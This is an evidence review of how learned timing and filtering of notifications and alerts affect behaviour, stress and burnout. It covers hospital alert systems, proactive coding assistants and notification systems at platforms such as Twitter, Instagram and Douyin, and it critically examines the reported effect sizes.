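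Two newer studies may add to this. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Promote Walking Behavior and Reduce Stationary Time* describes a pilot with only 18 participants that compares two weeks of rule-based prompts with two weeks of prompts adapted to each person. The adapted prompts come second because they draw on what the app learned during the rule-based weeks, so any loss of novelty would count against them. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the planned ADAPT trial, which will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks and give learned suggestions to half of them. That should be long enough to show whether the effect fades.

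### Feeling better

There is much less evidence that learned timing improves how people feel. Healthy Mind was an app for managing stress, but the trial didn't measure stress. Many studies of these interventions are at an even earlier stage. Of the 62 reviewed in *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, 71% aimed to evaluate whether the intervention was feasible, acceptable or usable.

Choi and colleagues did ask people how they felt about walking. After six weeks of messages, their attitudes had improved by between 0.5 and 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The study compared the same people before and after, so the improvement could partly reflect their expectations or the change of season. Attitudes to walking are also a narrower measure than wellbeing. The app sent its messages on a preset schedule, so learned timing did not contribute to the improvement.

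People's opinions of the messages are a poor measure of their wellbeing. In PEARL's exit survey, 37% of the learned group rated the messages as relevant and well tailored, compared with 27% of the random group and 25% of the fixed group. But in the group that received no messages, 11% also rated them favourably and 49% would have recommended them to friends or family. Only 28% of participants answered the survey, so people who found the messages tiresome may be missing from the results.

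Some newer work targets stress directly. *Developing and Testing a Brief Mindfulness Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Reduce Stress* describes an 18-day programme for people caring for someone with dementia. The first four days include daily half-hour education sessions with videos and coaching by phone. If the carers' stress fell, the coaching could be the reason, rather than the timing of the prompts.

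## Alerts at work and the evidence on burnout

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress and advises against using the term for other areas of life, so a claim that smarter alerts prevent burnout is about people's jobs. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition.

Trials of fitness apps and quieter phones provide little evidence about burnout. Hospitals provide more, because clinicians get many alerts and some employers survey them about burnout every year.

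### How researchers measure burnout

The best-known questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which covers exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness. Big surveys often use a few questions based on it. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, asks staff how often they would say "I feel burned out from my work" and "I worry that this job is hardening me emotionally". Answers range from never to every day. *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023) counts people as burned out if they answer "once a week" or more often to either question.

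A trial lasting days or weeks can rarely change such a score. The questions are about how often a feeling recurs, so answers given two weeks into a trial still mostly reflect the months before it. The cut-off also hides partial improvement, since someone who goes from feeling burned out every day to once a week still counts as burned out.

People recover slowly from burnout. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Burnout can exacerbate work stress, further promoting a vicious circle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Christian Dormann describing exhaustion that an evening, a weekend or even a holiday doesn't relieve. Two weeks of fewer alerts are unlikely to relieve it either.

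Most trials of alerts are also too small to detect a modest drop in burnout. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors are burned out and a new alert system would eventually lower that to 45%. A randomised trial would need about 1,560 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial of batched phone notifications had about 59 people in each group.

Lower stress doesn't guarantee lower burnout. Dormann and two colleagues combined 48 studies that followed a total of 26,319 workers over time. Stress raised later burnout, but burnout raised later stress much more. If that is right, an alert system that makes days slightly less stressful will probably reduce burnout even less.

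### Alert fatigue

Hospitals keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions in an electronic health record. The software displays an alert when, for example, a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Clinicians override most of these alerts, dismissing the warning and carrying on. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) reports override rates of 49% to 96%.

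Alert fatigue is the usual explanation, but researchers use the term for different things. It can mean cognitive overload, where clinicians get more information than they have time to deal with, or desensitisation, where they have seen so many useless alerts that they stop taking any seriously. A hospital needs to cut the total work that alerts create if the problem is overload, but the share of alerts worth reading matters more if it is desensitisation.

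Overrides are a poor measure of either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the prescription is justified. A falling override rate could mean that the alerts have improved, or that clinicians have started clicking "accept" to get rid of them.

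### Withholding alerts with machine learning

At New York University's hospitals, the number of active alerts that interrupt clinicians rose from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. A quieter alert, in a side tab, recommended the shingles vaccine. In December 2018, clinicians ordered the vaccine only 6% of the times this alert appeared.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes software called SmartCDS that withholds the shingles alerts clinicians are least likely to act on. Every day it estimates the chance that the clinician will respond to an alert at each upcoming appointment. The model uses the clinician's role, specialty and past responses, along with the patient's characteristics and history of shingles alerts and vaccine orders. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. The software withholds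 an alert if the estimated chance of a response falls below a threshold meant to remove about half of the alerts, but it never withholds one at a patient's first primary care visit.

In past data, clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 lowest-ranked alerts. The team then ran a six-week pilot, switching the software on and off in alternate weeks. The software withheld 15,425 of 35,315 alerts, or 44%. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the software on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

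However, the pilot included only three weeks of each, so it can't rule out a small loss. Five fewer orders a week would be about 260 a year. The team also couldn't tell what a clinician would have done about an alert that never appeared.

SmartCDS learns from clinicians' behavior, which doesn't always match what patients need. A doctor who ignores every shingles alert will get fewer of them, even if that doctor's patients haven't had the vaccine. Yahoo! JAPAN's system had a similar weakness because it learned from clicks.

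The pilot did not measure burnout as an outcome. A large effect on burnout would have been surprising because the shingles alert sat at the side of the screen, where clinicians could ignore it without clicking. Withholding it therefore reduced clutter more than interruptions.

Hospitals can also cut alerts without machine learning. Chen's team cites a project that turned off irrelevant alerts and adjusted the frequency of others based on severity, after which overrides fell from 33.6 to 4.6 per 100 orders. In another project, an intensive care unit kept only the drug-interaction alerts that were clinically relevant there, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. That number is more informative than an override rate because it is a count of dangerous prescriptions.

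The intensive care example comes from *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI methods for improving drug alerts in hospitals. Some of the systems predict how a doctor will respond to an alert. Others look for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient, which can reveal errors that ordinary rules miss. Only ten studies met the review's criteria. Hospitals had put the AI-based alerts into practice in two of them, and no team had tested its model on data from outside the original setting. The share of alerts that proved correct ranged from 9% to 100%, so good results in one hospital are weak evidence that a system will work in another.

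### Alarms on patient monitors

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a threshold, and many of these alarms require no treatment. One remedy is to train a model to tell true alarms from false ones. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (2025) describes using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A hospital can set how many trees must classify an alarm as false before it is silenced. If it requires 95 of 100 trees instead of 51, the monitor will miss fewer emergencies but sound more false alarms.

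Another remedy is to set a different threshold for each patient, because a heart rate that is dangerous for one person may be normal for another. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (2024) describes a German project, INALO, that aims to suggest such thresholds from earlier monitoring data, alarm logs and medical records.

Research on better alarm management mostly measures the alarms themselves. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviews nine intensive care studies, which generally reported fewer alarms and less alarm fatigue among nurses. The changes tested included staff training, new procedures and adjustments to the monitors. Few of the studies checked whether patients did better, and the reviewers want further evaluation of how AI affects patients and nurses' workload.

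### Does cutting messages reduce burnout?

Doctors who get more messages are sometimes more burned out. Tai-Seale, Dillon and colleagues (2019), in *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms*, counted the messages reaching doctors in one large practice. The average doctor received 243 a week, including 114 from the health record software, 53 from colleagues and 30 from patients. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that doctors who got more software-generated messages than average had a 40% higher probability of burnout (for example, 42% instead of 30%).

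A larger study, *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout* (Baxter, Radha Saseendrakumar and colleagues, 2022), analysed 1.45 million messages to 609 doctors. It found no significant association between burnout and the number, length or emotional tone of the messages. Tai-Seale worked on this study too, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. U.S. Medicine's *Primary Care Provider Burnout Linked to Secure Patient Message Volumes* reported on a 2025 survey that did find a link between burnout and messages from patients.

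Even a consistent link wouldn't show that messages cause burnout. Doctors with more patients get more messages, but they also have more appointments, paperwork and difficult decisions. Burned-out doctors may also fall behind and get more reminders, though that is a guess.

The Veterans Health Administration offers a better test because it changed the number of notifications. In 2017 it restricted the mandatory notifications in its health record to a standard list plus local priorities, and trained clinicians to turn off others they didn't need. The average fell from 128 a day to 114. But the change varied widely between facilities, and some that had already cut back had to turn notifications on again.

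*Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* compares burnout at 138 facilities in 2018 with burnout at the same facilities in 2016, using survey responses from 6,459 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Neither increases nor decreases in notifications, small or large, were significantly associated with burnout. In the 20 facilities with the biggest cuts, the average fell from 159 notifications a day to 83.

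Burnout fell almost everywhere over those two years. In facilities where notifications hardly changed, burnout fell from 51% to 44%. In the seven where notifications rose most, from 83 a day to 142, it fell from 61% to 46%. The extra notifications presumably didn't cause the larger drop. Those seven facilities had the highest burnout to begin with, and extreme values tend to move back towards the average.

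Given these figures, simple before-and-after studies can be misleading. A hospital that cut its notifications in 2017 and surveyed its staff before and after would probably have seen burnout fall, and could easily have credited the cuts even if they had no effect.

The study has weaknesses of its own. Facilities weren't assigned their changes at random, and different people may have answered the survey each year. Roughly 40% of staff didn't answer, perhaps including some of the most exhausted. Most importantly, a count of notifications is a crude measure of work. If clinicians had already been ignoring the notifications that disappeared, their workload would have barely changed.

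Choosing which notifications to cut is also difficult. A doctor interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* (2025) wanted to know immediately about some of a patient's emergency visits and appointments with other doctors, but didn't need to know about others. The notifications for both might have the same label, so filtering by message type would not separate them.

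The result still counts against the simple claim that fewer notifications mean less burnout. Nearly halving notifications in some facilities had no detectable effect on burnout, and the study had far more participants than any trial of notification timing that measured stress. A different intervention that cut the right notifications, along with other sources of strain, might work better.

### Stress and output in office work

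Office workers face a less dangerous version of the same problem, and their stress and productivity don't always improve together. In Kushlev and Dunn's experiment, checking email less often slightly lowered people's daily stress but didn't make them feel more productive. In Fitz's trial, receiving notifications in three batches a day improved both. Both experiments relied on self-reported productivity, which is weaker evidence than a count of finished work.

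Delaying other people's messages also deals with only part of the problem, because it doesn't stop people from interrupting themselves. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on a system's architecture or security. Those times are far longer than the seconds of slowing in laboratory experiments, and they suggest why protected hours for concentrated work are attractive. They also cite an analysis of 4,910 recorded tasks by 17 developers, which found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than interruptions from outside.

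Unrequested information can hinder work even when it relates to the task. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 34 finance professionals to carry out a complex valuation using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. From the transcripts, they estimated extraneous load, the mental effort that comes from how information is presented rather than from the task itself. Parts of the work with a higher estimated load tended to be lower in quality. The strongest predictor of a decline was the model moving the conversation to a different part of the task. Less experienced professionals seemed to be more affected.

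This is a correlation, and an analyst's confusion may cause both a messy conversation and a poor valuation. Lepine and colleagues also estimated the load from text, because they chose not to interrupt people with questionnaires. They studied the quality of work, so their results don't show whether the disorganised conversations were stressful.

### AI assistants that speak unprompted

Unlike most AI assistants, a proactive assistant offers help without being asked, so it needs a way to decide when to do so. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that an assistant for programmers should choose between four actions: notify, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. It would pick the action with the greatest expected usefulness after subtracting the harm of interrupting, much as Horvitz's alerting software did. They checked the public documentation of five widely used coding agents, including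 GitHub Copilot and Claude Code Routines. None documented a meaningful calculation of that harm or treated silence as a deliberate choice.

Research prototypes mostly use simpler rules. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built an assistant that infers what a programmer is doing from activity in the code editor:

- While the programmer is typing or dealing with an earlier suggestion, it stays silent.
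- After five seconds of inactivity, it can offer suggestions, but no more than once every 20 seconds.
- If the programmer runs the code and gets an error, it offers help immediately.

If the programmer starts typing again before the suggestions are ready, the assistant discards them.

The team tested this with 65 students, who each spent 20 minutes programming with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. One group had the assistant just described, and 90% of them preferred it to ordinary chat. A second group could also preview each suggestion in their own code, and 80% of them preferred that version to ordinary chat. The third group had a "persistent" assistant that waited five seconds between suggestions, and only 47% preferred it. Some called it distracting or annoying.

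The 90% and 47% each compare one of the proactive assistants with ordinary chat, in a different group of students, though people sometimes quote them as if the students had chosen between the two assistants. Besides its different timing, the persistent assistant offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and Chen and colleagues had removed some of the instructions that guided what it suggested. The lower preference for it could be a reaction to more suggestions, worse ones or worse timing.

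The ordinary chat assistant also couldn't read the student's code, while all the proactive ones could. Several students gave this as a reason for their preference. A fairer comparison would have given the chat assistant the same access and had it respond only to questions.

Here too, higher output didn't always mean a better experience. Students with any of the three proactive assistants completed 12% to 18% more of the work, measured by automated tests. The persistent version's gain was about 12%, so an employer looking only at output might choose an assistant that half its staff would rather not have. The experiment lasted 40 minutes, so it can't show whether the annoyance would fade or build up over months.

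Professional programmers also seem more receptive at the end of a piece of work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 of them for five days as an AI assistant made 229 unprompted offers of help. The programmers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when they had saved a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had rejected an edit by the AI. This fits the theory of breakpoints, but someone who has just rejected one AI suggestion may not want another.

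### Waiting before suggesting code

Timing decisions come up much more often in autocomplete tools, which can suggest code every time a programmer pauses. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested how long such a tool should wait before making a suggestion.

Once a minute, their system classifies the programmer's activity as writing new code or debugging. Before showing a suggestion, it waits between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds after the last keystroke for new code, and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds for debugging. The wait is shorter if the programmer has been accepting suggestions. By the system's formula, the delay for new code settles at 1.4 seconds for someone who accepts nothing, about 1.17 seconds for someone who accepts 15% of suggestions, and about 0.93 seconds at 30%. The delay can change by no more than a tenth of a second each minute, so the programmer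 doesn't notice sudden jumps.

The researchers ran the tool for two months, first with no delay, then with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally with the adaptive delay.

| Delay | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Acceptance of suggestions nearly quadrupled, from 4.9% to 18.6%, but about three-quarters of the gain came with the fixed delay. Most of the benefit apparently came from not making suggestions in the middle of typing, which requires no learning.

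The evidence for the extra gain from adaptation is weak. Only nine people used the tool regularly. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice or a change of project could explain the rise. The difference between fixed and adaptive delays just passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045), but that calculation treats every suggestion as independent. Hundreds of suggestions to the same nine people provide much less information than hundreds of independent ones would.

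The same researchers also tested a filter that decides whether to request a code suggestion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a model that uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent errors to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. After the team introduced the filter, the tool made about 35% fewer requests and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

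The filter can't directly account for all of that. Even if it had blocked only suggestions that people would have rejected, acceptance would have risen only to 18.4 ÷ 0.65 = 28.3%. Something else must also have changed; perhaps people paid more attention once suggestions became rarer, or were working on easier code.

Neither study measured stress or burnout. A higher acceptance rate also saves money for the tool's operator, who pays to generate every suggestion. Requests to the model per accepted suggestion fell from 20.4 with no delay to 5.4 with the adaptive delay. That saving is a good reason to use such a system, but it is not evidence that programmers end the week less tired.

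### More work and closer monitoring

Fewer alerts can save time without reducing anyone's workload. In a news release about the changes to its message system, the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that clinicians were spending an hour and a half less on messages each week. It expected this to free them for more meaningful work and more time with patients.

Early results show that clinicians saved time, but how they used it is conjecture. If each used the 90 minutes for longer appointments or to go home earlier, their days might become easier. If managers filled the time with three more half-hour appointments a week, clinicians would have fewer messages but more patients, each of whom brings new test results and messages. The same could happen to programmers whose assistants help them finish 12% more work, once their managers expect it. Such pressure could help explain why fewer notifications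 didn't reduce burnout among the veterans' clinicians, but the study has no data on it.

The data that improve timing could also let employers monitor their staff. Al Awad and colleagues recorded 35 measures of activity every minute, including typing speed, file edits and commands. Their system also labelled each minute as writing or debugging. If the log included names, a manager could use it to see who types slowly or spends whole afternoons on one bug. SmartCDS likewise builds a profile of how often each clinician responds to alerts.

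These papers document the collection of data, but not its misuse. The programmers in both autocomplete studies consented, and the researchers anonymized the logs. The filter never inspects the code, partly because of concerns about surveillance. An employer that installed such a tool for everyone might not offer the same protections, and staff who suspected it was timing them could find it more stressful than the interruptions.

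Finding bad alerts also requires some monitoring. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers track response times and the reasons for overrides, because an override rate alone is misleading. A hospital can do this by comparing alerts across a whole ward. If it keeps figures for each nurse, data meant to identify useless alerts can be used in that nurse's performance review.

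## How platforms learn whether and when to send

A social network can train a model to predict how likely someone is to open each notification. Those predictions help it choose between notifications, but not decide whether to send one at all. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Should I send this notification?*, based on their work at Twitter. Sending a notification always creates some chance, however small, that the person will open it, so a system that counts only immediate opens will always send.

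People who get too many irrelevant notifications may later turn them off, delete the app or learn to ignore them. Twitter had dealt with this by manually setting a daily limit on notifications and a minimum predicted chance that the user would open one, with separate values for each of six types of user. Staff found the minimums by running A/B tests, which they rarely repeated because the tests took so much work.

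### Counting later opens

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the minimums with a system that also gives credit for future opens:

total value = y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + γ³y₃ + …

Each y is 1 if the person opens that notification and 0 if they ignore it or never get it. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much weight later opens get. At γ = 0, only the current notification matters, so the system always sends. At γ = 0.9, an open ten notifications from now counts about a third as much as an open now.

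To use this formula, the system needs a model of how one notification affects the response to the next. Twitter's model used streaks: someone who has opened the last three notifications has a streak of 3, and if they ignore the next one, their streak becomes −1. In Twitter's logs, people were more likely than usual to open a notification after a run of opens and less likely after a run of ignored ones. The team compared each person with their own open rate from an earlier period, because otherwise the long streaks of keen users would have exaggerated the pattern.

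Even so, the pattern doesn't prove that ignoring one notification makes people ignore the next. Someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends will have long streaks whatever Twitter sends. The team therefore multiplied the effect by κ (kappa), the share they assumed to be causal. If people on a certain streak open 30% less than usual, κ = 0.2 reduces that to 6%. Setting κ to 0 assumes that notifications have no effect on later behaviour, so the system goes back to always sending. The team couldn't work out the right value from the logs, so they tried several on real users.

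An invented example shows how the system reaches a decision. Suppose that each open leads to 0.05 extra opens in future, after discounting, and each ignored notification leads to 0.05 fewer. If p is the chance that the person opens this notification,

value of sending = p × (1 + 0.05) − (1 − p) × 0.05 = 1.10p − 0.05

This is positive only if p is above about 4.5%. A notification with a 10% chance of being opened adds 0.06 opens on average, and one with a 2% chance subtracts 0.028. If an ignored notification reduced future opens by 0.10 instead of 0.05, the break-even chance would rise to 8.7%.

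Twitter's system did a longer version of this calculation, working backwards through a series of future notifications. It stored the break-even chance for every combination of user type and streak, so it needed only a table lookup to decide whether to send.

The model leaves out some of what annoys people. An unsent notification doesn't change the streak, so in the model two weeks of silence would do nothing to restore someone's interest. The burden measure in HeartSteps, by contrast, shrinks whenever the app sends nothing. The model also counts a notification as a success if someone opens it and regrets doing so. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an open doesn't guarantee the person got any value from it.

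### The test at Twitter

For 33 days, Twitter compared the learned policies with its existing rules and with sending everything up to the daily limit. Some groups also had a higher limit. The table shows each group's results relative to those under the existing rules.

| Policy | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
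| Send everything | Raised by 1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% |
| Send everything | Raised by 2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | Raised by 2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | Unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | Raised by 1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

The best learned policy sent 5.79% fewer notifications but raised the number of daily users by 0.20%. People opened a larger share of the notifications they received, so total opens rose by about 1.7%. A stricter policy cut notifications by 13.08% but reduced daily users by 0.34%.

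The table doesn't isolate the effect of κ because the daily limits also differed. The best policy could send two more notifications than usual on days with plenty of promising material, while the policy with κ = 0.4 could not. Picking the best of three policies after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its advantage.

Sending everything brought in more daily users than any learned policy, but it was inefficient. With the highest limit, every 100 extra notifications produced only about as many additional opens as 22 ordinary ones. The test didn't show that so many unwanted notifications led people to turn them off, which is the eventual harm that sending fewer is meant to prevent. The number of users with notifications on changed by no more than 0.10% under any policy, and no change was statistically significant. But opt-outs are rare, so the test could have missed a real increase,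 and a month may be too short for one to appear.

### What a notification adds

Counting opens can also overstate a notification's effect, because the person might have used the app anyway. Instagram's owner, Meta, found this problem with a daily digest, a notification that lists stories (short-lived posts) a person hasn't viewed. A model that predicted clicks sent many of the digests to heavy Instagram users who would probably have seen the stories without prompting.

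Instagram's engineers switched to uplift modelling, which estimates the difference that a notification makes:

uplift = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

The two approaches can favour different people, as in this invented example:

| | Chance of clicking | Active if sent | Active if not sent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 20% | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
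| Occasional user | 6% | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Sending 1,000 digests to people like the occasional user would make 50 more of them active, compared with only 10 more among people like the frequent user. Targeting based on a click model would still favor the frequent user.

Nobody can observe what a person would do both with and without the same digest. Instagram therefore randomised each send, as the first HeartSteps trial did, by withholding each eligible digest with a probability of 50%. Its engineers trained a neural network on these data to predict the uplift for each user, meaning how much sending the digest would change that user's behaviour.

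Instagram's engineers also had to choose a cut-off score for sending digests. The model's scores drifted over time, so a fixed cut-off might let through 30% of digests one week and 40% the next. The engineers solved this by converting each score into a rank. The company still chooses what share of digests to send. If it chooses 30%, the digests ranked in the top 30% go out.

Meta reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer digests than with the click model and saw no decline in engagement. It gives no figures for either result, so it isn't clear how large a decline the test could have missed.

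Uplift modelling tends to move notifications away from regular users and towards people who visit less often. Pinterest also saw its largest gains among dormant users after it introduced a new model for choosing what its notifications recommend. They opened 1.72% more notifications, about twice the increase among all users, according to *UniPinRec* (2026). The number of weekly users rose by 0.09%.

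The gap between opens and added activity can be very large. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, report an 11-month randomised trial with 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. All three work for Aampe, which makes the system they tested. The system chose the time, channel and wording of messages for 90% of the users, and the rest got the app's standard messages.

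In the first four months, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with any engagement rose by only 2.8%, and days with a conversion (the action the company ultimately wants, such as an order) rose by 0.3%. Part of this gap arises because the 65.3% increase started from a smaller base. If notifications had accounted for 4% of active days, for example, a 65% increase would have added only 2.6% to the total. People may also have tapped a notification on days when they would have opened the app anyway. A company that looked only at notification opens would greatly overestimate what the system had achieved.

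Marketers supplied new material during those four months and then stopped. Over the next seven months, the gain in engaged days averaged 2.4%, and it was shrinking by the end. A system like this may therefore need people to keep supplying new messages, even if it learns by itself when to send them.

### Spreading a daily quota

Once a platform has decided how many notifications to send someone, it still has to decide when. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TIM*, describe how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, does this. A separate algorithm sets a daily quota for each person. The timing model then divides the day into equal slots and uses the person's history to predict how likely they are to click a notification in each one. It treats working days and rest days differently. The app divides the quota in proportion to the predictions:

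notifications in a slot = quota × click rate in that slot ÷ sum of the click rates in all slots

Suppose someone has a quota of six notifications a day, and the day has three slots with predicted click rates of 2% in the morning, 1% in the afternoon and 3% in the evening. The formula gives them two in the morning, one in the afternoon and three in the evening. On average they would click 0.14 times a day, compared with 0.12 if the app sent two in each slot.

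Sending all six in the evening would produce 0.18 clicks, if the click rate held up. To prevent bunching, Ji and colleagues subtract a penalty from the expected clicks. They square the number of notifications in each slot, add the squares and multiply the sum by a weight, so the penalty grows quickly when one slot gets many. In the example, a weight of 0.005 makes two, one and three the best split. The team chose the weight that leads to this proportional rule and did not measure how much bunched notifications bother people.

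Possible notifications come up at irregular times, such as when someone posts a video. Each time, the app compares how many notifications it has sent with how many it should have sent by then. Halfway through the evening slot in the example, it should have sent 4.5. If it has sent three or fewer, it sends the new one. If it has sent four, it sends the new one with a probability of 50%, and if it has sent five, it doesn't send it.

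Kuaishou compared this approach with spreading the same quotas evenly over the day. The click rate rose by 1.217% and the number of daily users by 0.100%. The 0.066% rise in watch time was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The number of notifications hardly changed, so the test mostly isolates the effect of timing, which was small. A third group got notifications timed to the average daily pattern of all users, and its click rate rose by 0.437%. More than a third of the improvement in clicks therefore didn't depend on predicting each person's habits.

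Kuaishou also measured how many people switched notifications off within a day. The rate was 0.448% higher with the timing model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Ji and colleagues conclude that the model avoids excessive disturbance, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.8% to a rise of about 1.7%.

### Setting a target for the future

Newer systems, such as LinkedIn's, set notification volume and timing together. At regular intervals, LinkedIn's system takes each person's highest-ranked notification and either sends it as a push notification, shows it only as a badge on the app's icon or withholds it. Its rewards are predicted clicks and actual visits, with a penalty for sending too much.

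*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that makes the choice. It is a decision transformer, which uses the type of neural network behind chatbots. Given a record of past situations, actions and rewards, and a target for future reward, it predicts the action most likely to go with that target. An unrealistically high target can produce poor decisions because the training data contain nothing like it. LinkedIn therefore set its targets at around the 70th percentile of the model's predicted distribution of rewards for each situation. In a series of A/B tests, raising the target for clicks also raised the click rate, so staff can change the system's priorities without retraining it.

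In a one-week test on 2% of users, LinkedIn's new model increased visits by 0.72% and reduced notifications by 1.68% compared with its previous learning system. The click rate didn't change reliably. The new model also used over ten times as much input data about users and notifications, which may explain part of the gain. A week is too short to tell whether people grow tired of the new pattern.

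### Douyin's self-scheduling system

A system that checks each user at fixed intervals either uses a lot of computing power or misses good moments between checks. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app with over a billion users, previously avoided regular checks by planning each person's notifications before the day began, but the plan couldn't account for what the person did during the day. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, STEPS, which sets the time of its own next check.

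Its reward combines activity with opt-outs:

reward = activity − λ × opt-outs

The system receives a reward of 1 when a person becomes active that day and nothing for later visits. If the person opts out, it loses λ. Suppose that notifying 1,000 people makes 20 more of them active and leads 4 to opt out. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 18.

In training, λ varied at random between 0 and 1 so that staff could adjust it later without retraining the models. Even when λ is 1, the penalty for an opt-out is no larger than the credit for one active day. That is light, since someone who opts out may not get another notification from the app for years.

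Three models, which the paper calls agents, work in a loop:

1. **Planning.** A decision transformer predicts how long to wait before the next check, up to 24 hours.
2. **Filtering.** When that time comes, a small neural network estimates whether a notification is likely to be worthwhile. It uses data about the person and the situation but ignores the content, and it stops most checks here.
3. **Execution.** A second decision transformer considers what Douyin could send and decides whether to send it. The planning model then sets the next wait.

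To predict the wait, the planning model divides the possible waits into 100 intervals and estimates the chance that the wait should last beyond each one. It then multiplies each interval's length by that chance and adds the results. For example, if there were only three intervals, ending at 20 minutes, one hour and three hours, with chances of 90%, 60% and 20%, the wait would be 20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6 + 120 × 0.2 = 66 minutes. The intervals are narrowest where waits are most common, which makes the model more precise about short waits. This helps because a half-hour error matters more for a ten-minute wait than for a ten-hour one.

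The execution model estimates the future reward from sending and from not sending. Zhang and colleagues trained it to assume that the best available choice would follow each decision, because the old system had made some poor decisions in the logs. In their test, the gain in activity from this method lasted, while the gain from learning only from what had followed each logged decision faded almost to zero.

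The filter mainly saves computing power, because the execution step has to rank the possible videos and so uses more than 50 times as much per check. The filter also enforces fixed limits, which block notifications for some minutes after the last one and after the person has used the app. Events such as a favourite creator starting a live broadcast can trigger a check at any time, but these checks must pass the filter too.

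Douyin tested the system for 14 days, assigning devices at random. The table compares the system and a version of the fixed-interval method each with planning the day in advance.

| System | Active days | Opt-outs | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at fixed intervals | −0.0670% | +0.0205% | +6.548% |
| STEPS | +0.2843% | −1.9089% | −79.42% |

For someone who uses Douyin 20 days a month, a gain of 0.2843% is about one extra day of use every year and a half. Across a billion such people, it would be about 57 million extra days a month, which is why platforms pursue gains this small. Opt-outs fell by a larger percentage. Of every 1,000 people who would have turned notifications off, about 19 kept them on.

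Zhang and colleagues report that the planning model accounted for 0.1808 percentage points of the gain in active days and the execution model for 0.1035. The two models' contributions add up exactly to the totals for all three measures, including computing, where separate percentage savings would normally overlap. The team may have added up the results of separate tests rather than tested the complete system once. If so, the combined effect is less certain than it appears in the table.

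### Who got more and who got fewer

Notifications from Douyin became more spread out. After the planning model came in, the share of gaps shorter than 20 minutes fell by 35.93%, and the typical (median) gap grew by 25.6%. The execution model's way of estimating future rewards also changed how many notifications people got in a day:

| Notifications a day | Change in share of users |
|---|---|
| None | −4.06% |
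| 1 to 20 | +20.31% |
| 21 to 30 | −6.87% |
| More than 30 | −9.30% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users had been getting more than 30 notifications a day, about 9.1% still would. If the four groups cover everyone, the figures also imply that at most about a third of users were getting 1 to 20 a day beforehand, and that the rest were getting either none or more than 20 from this one app.

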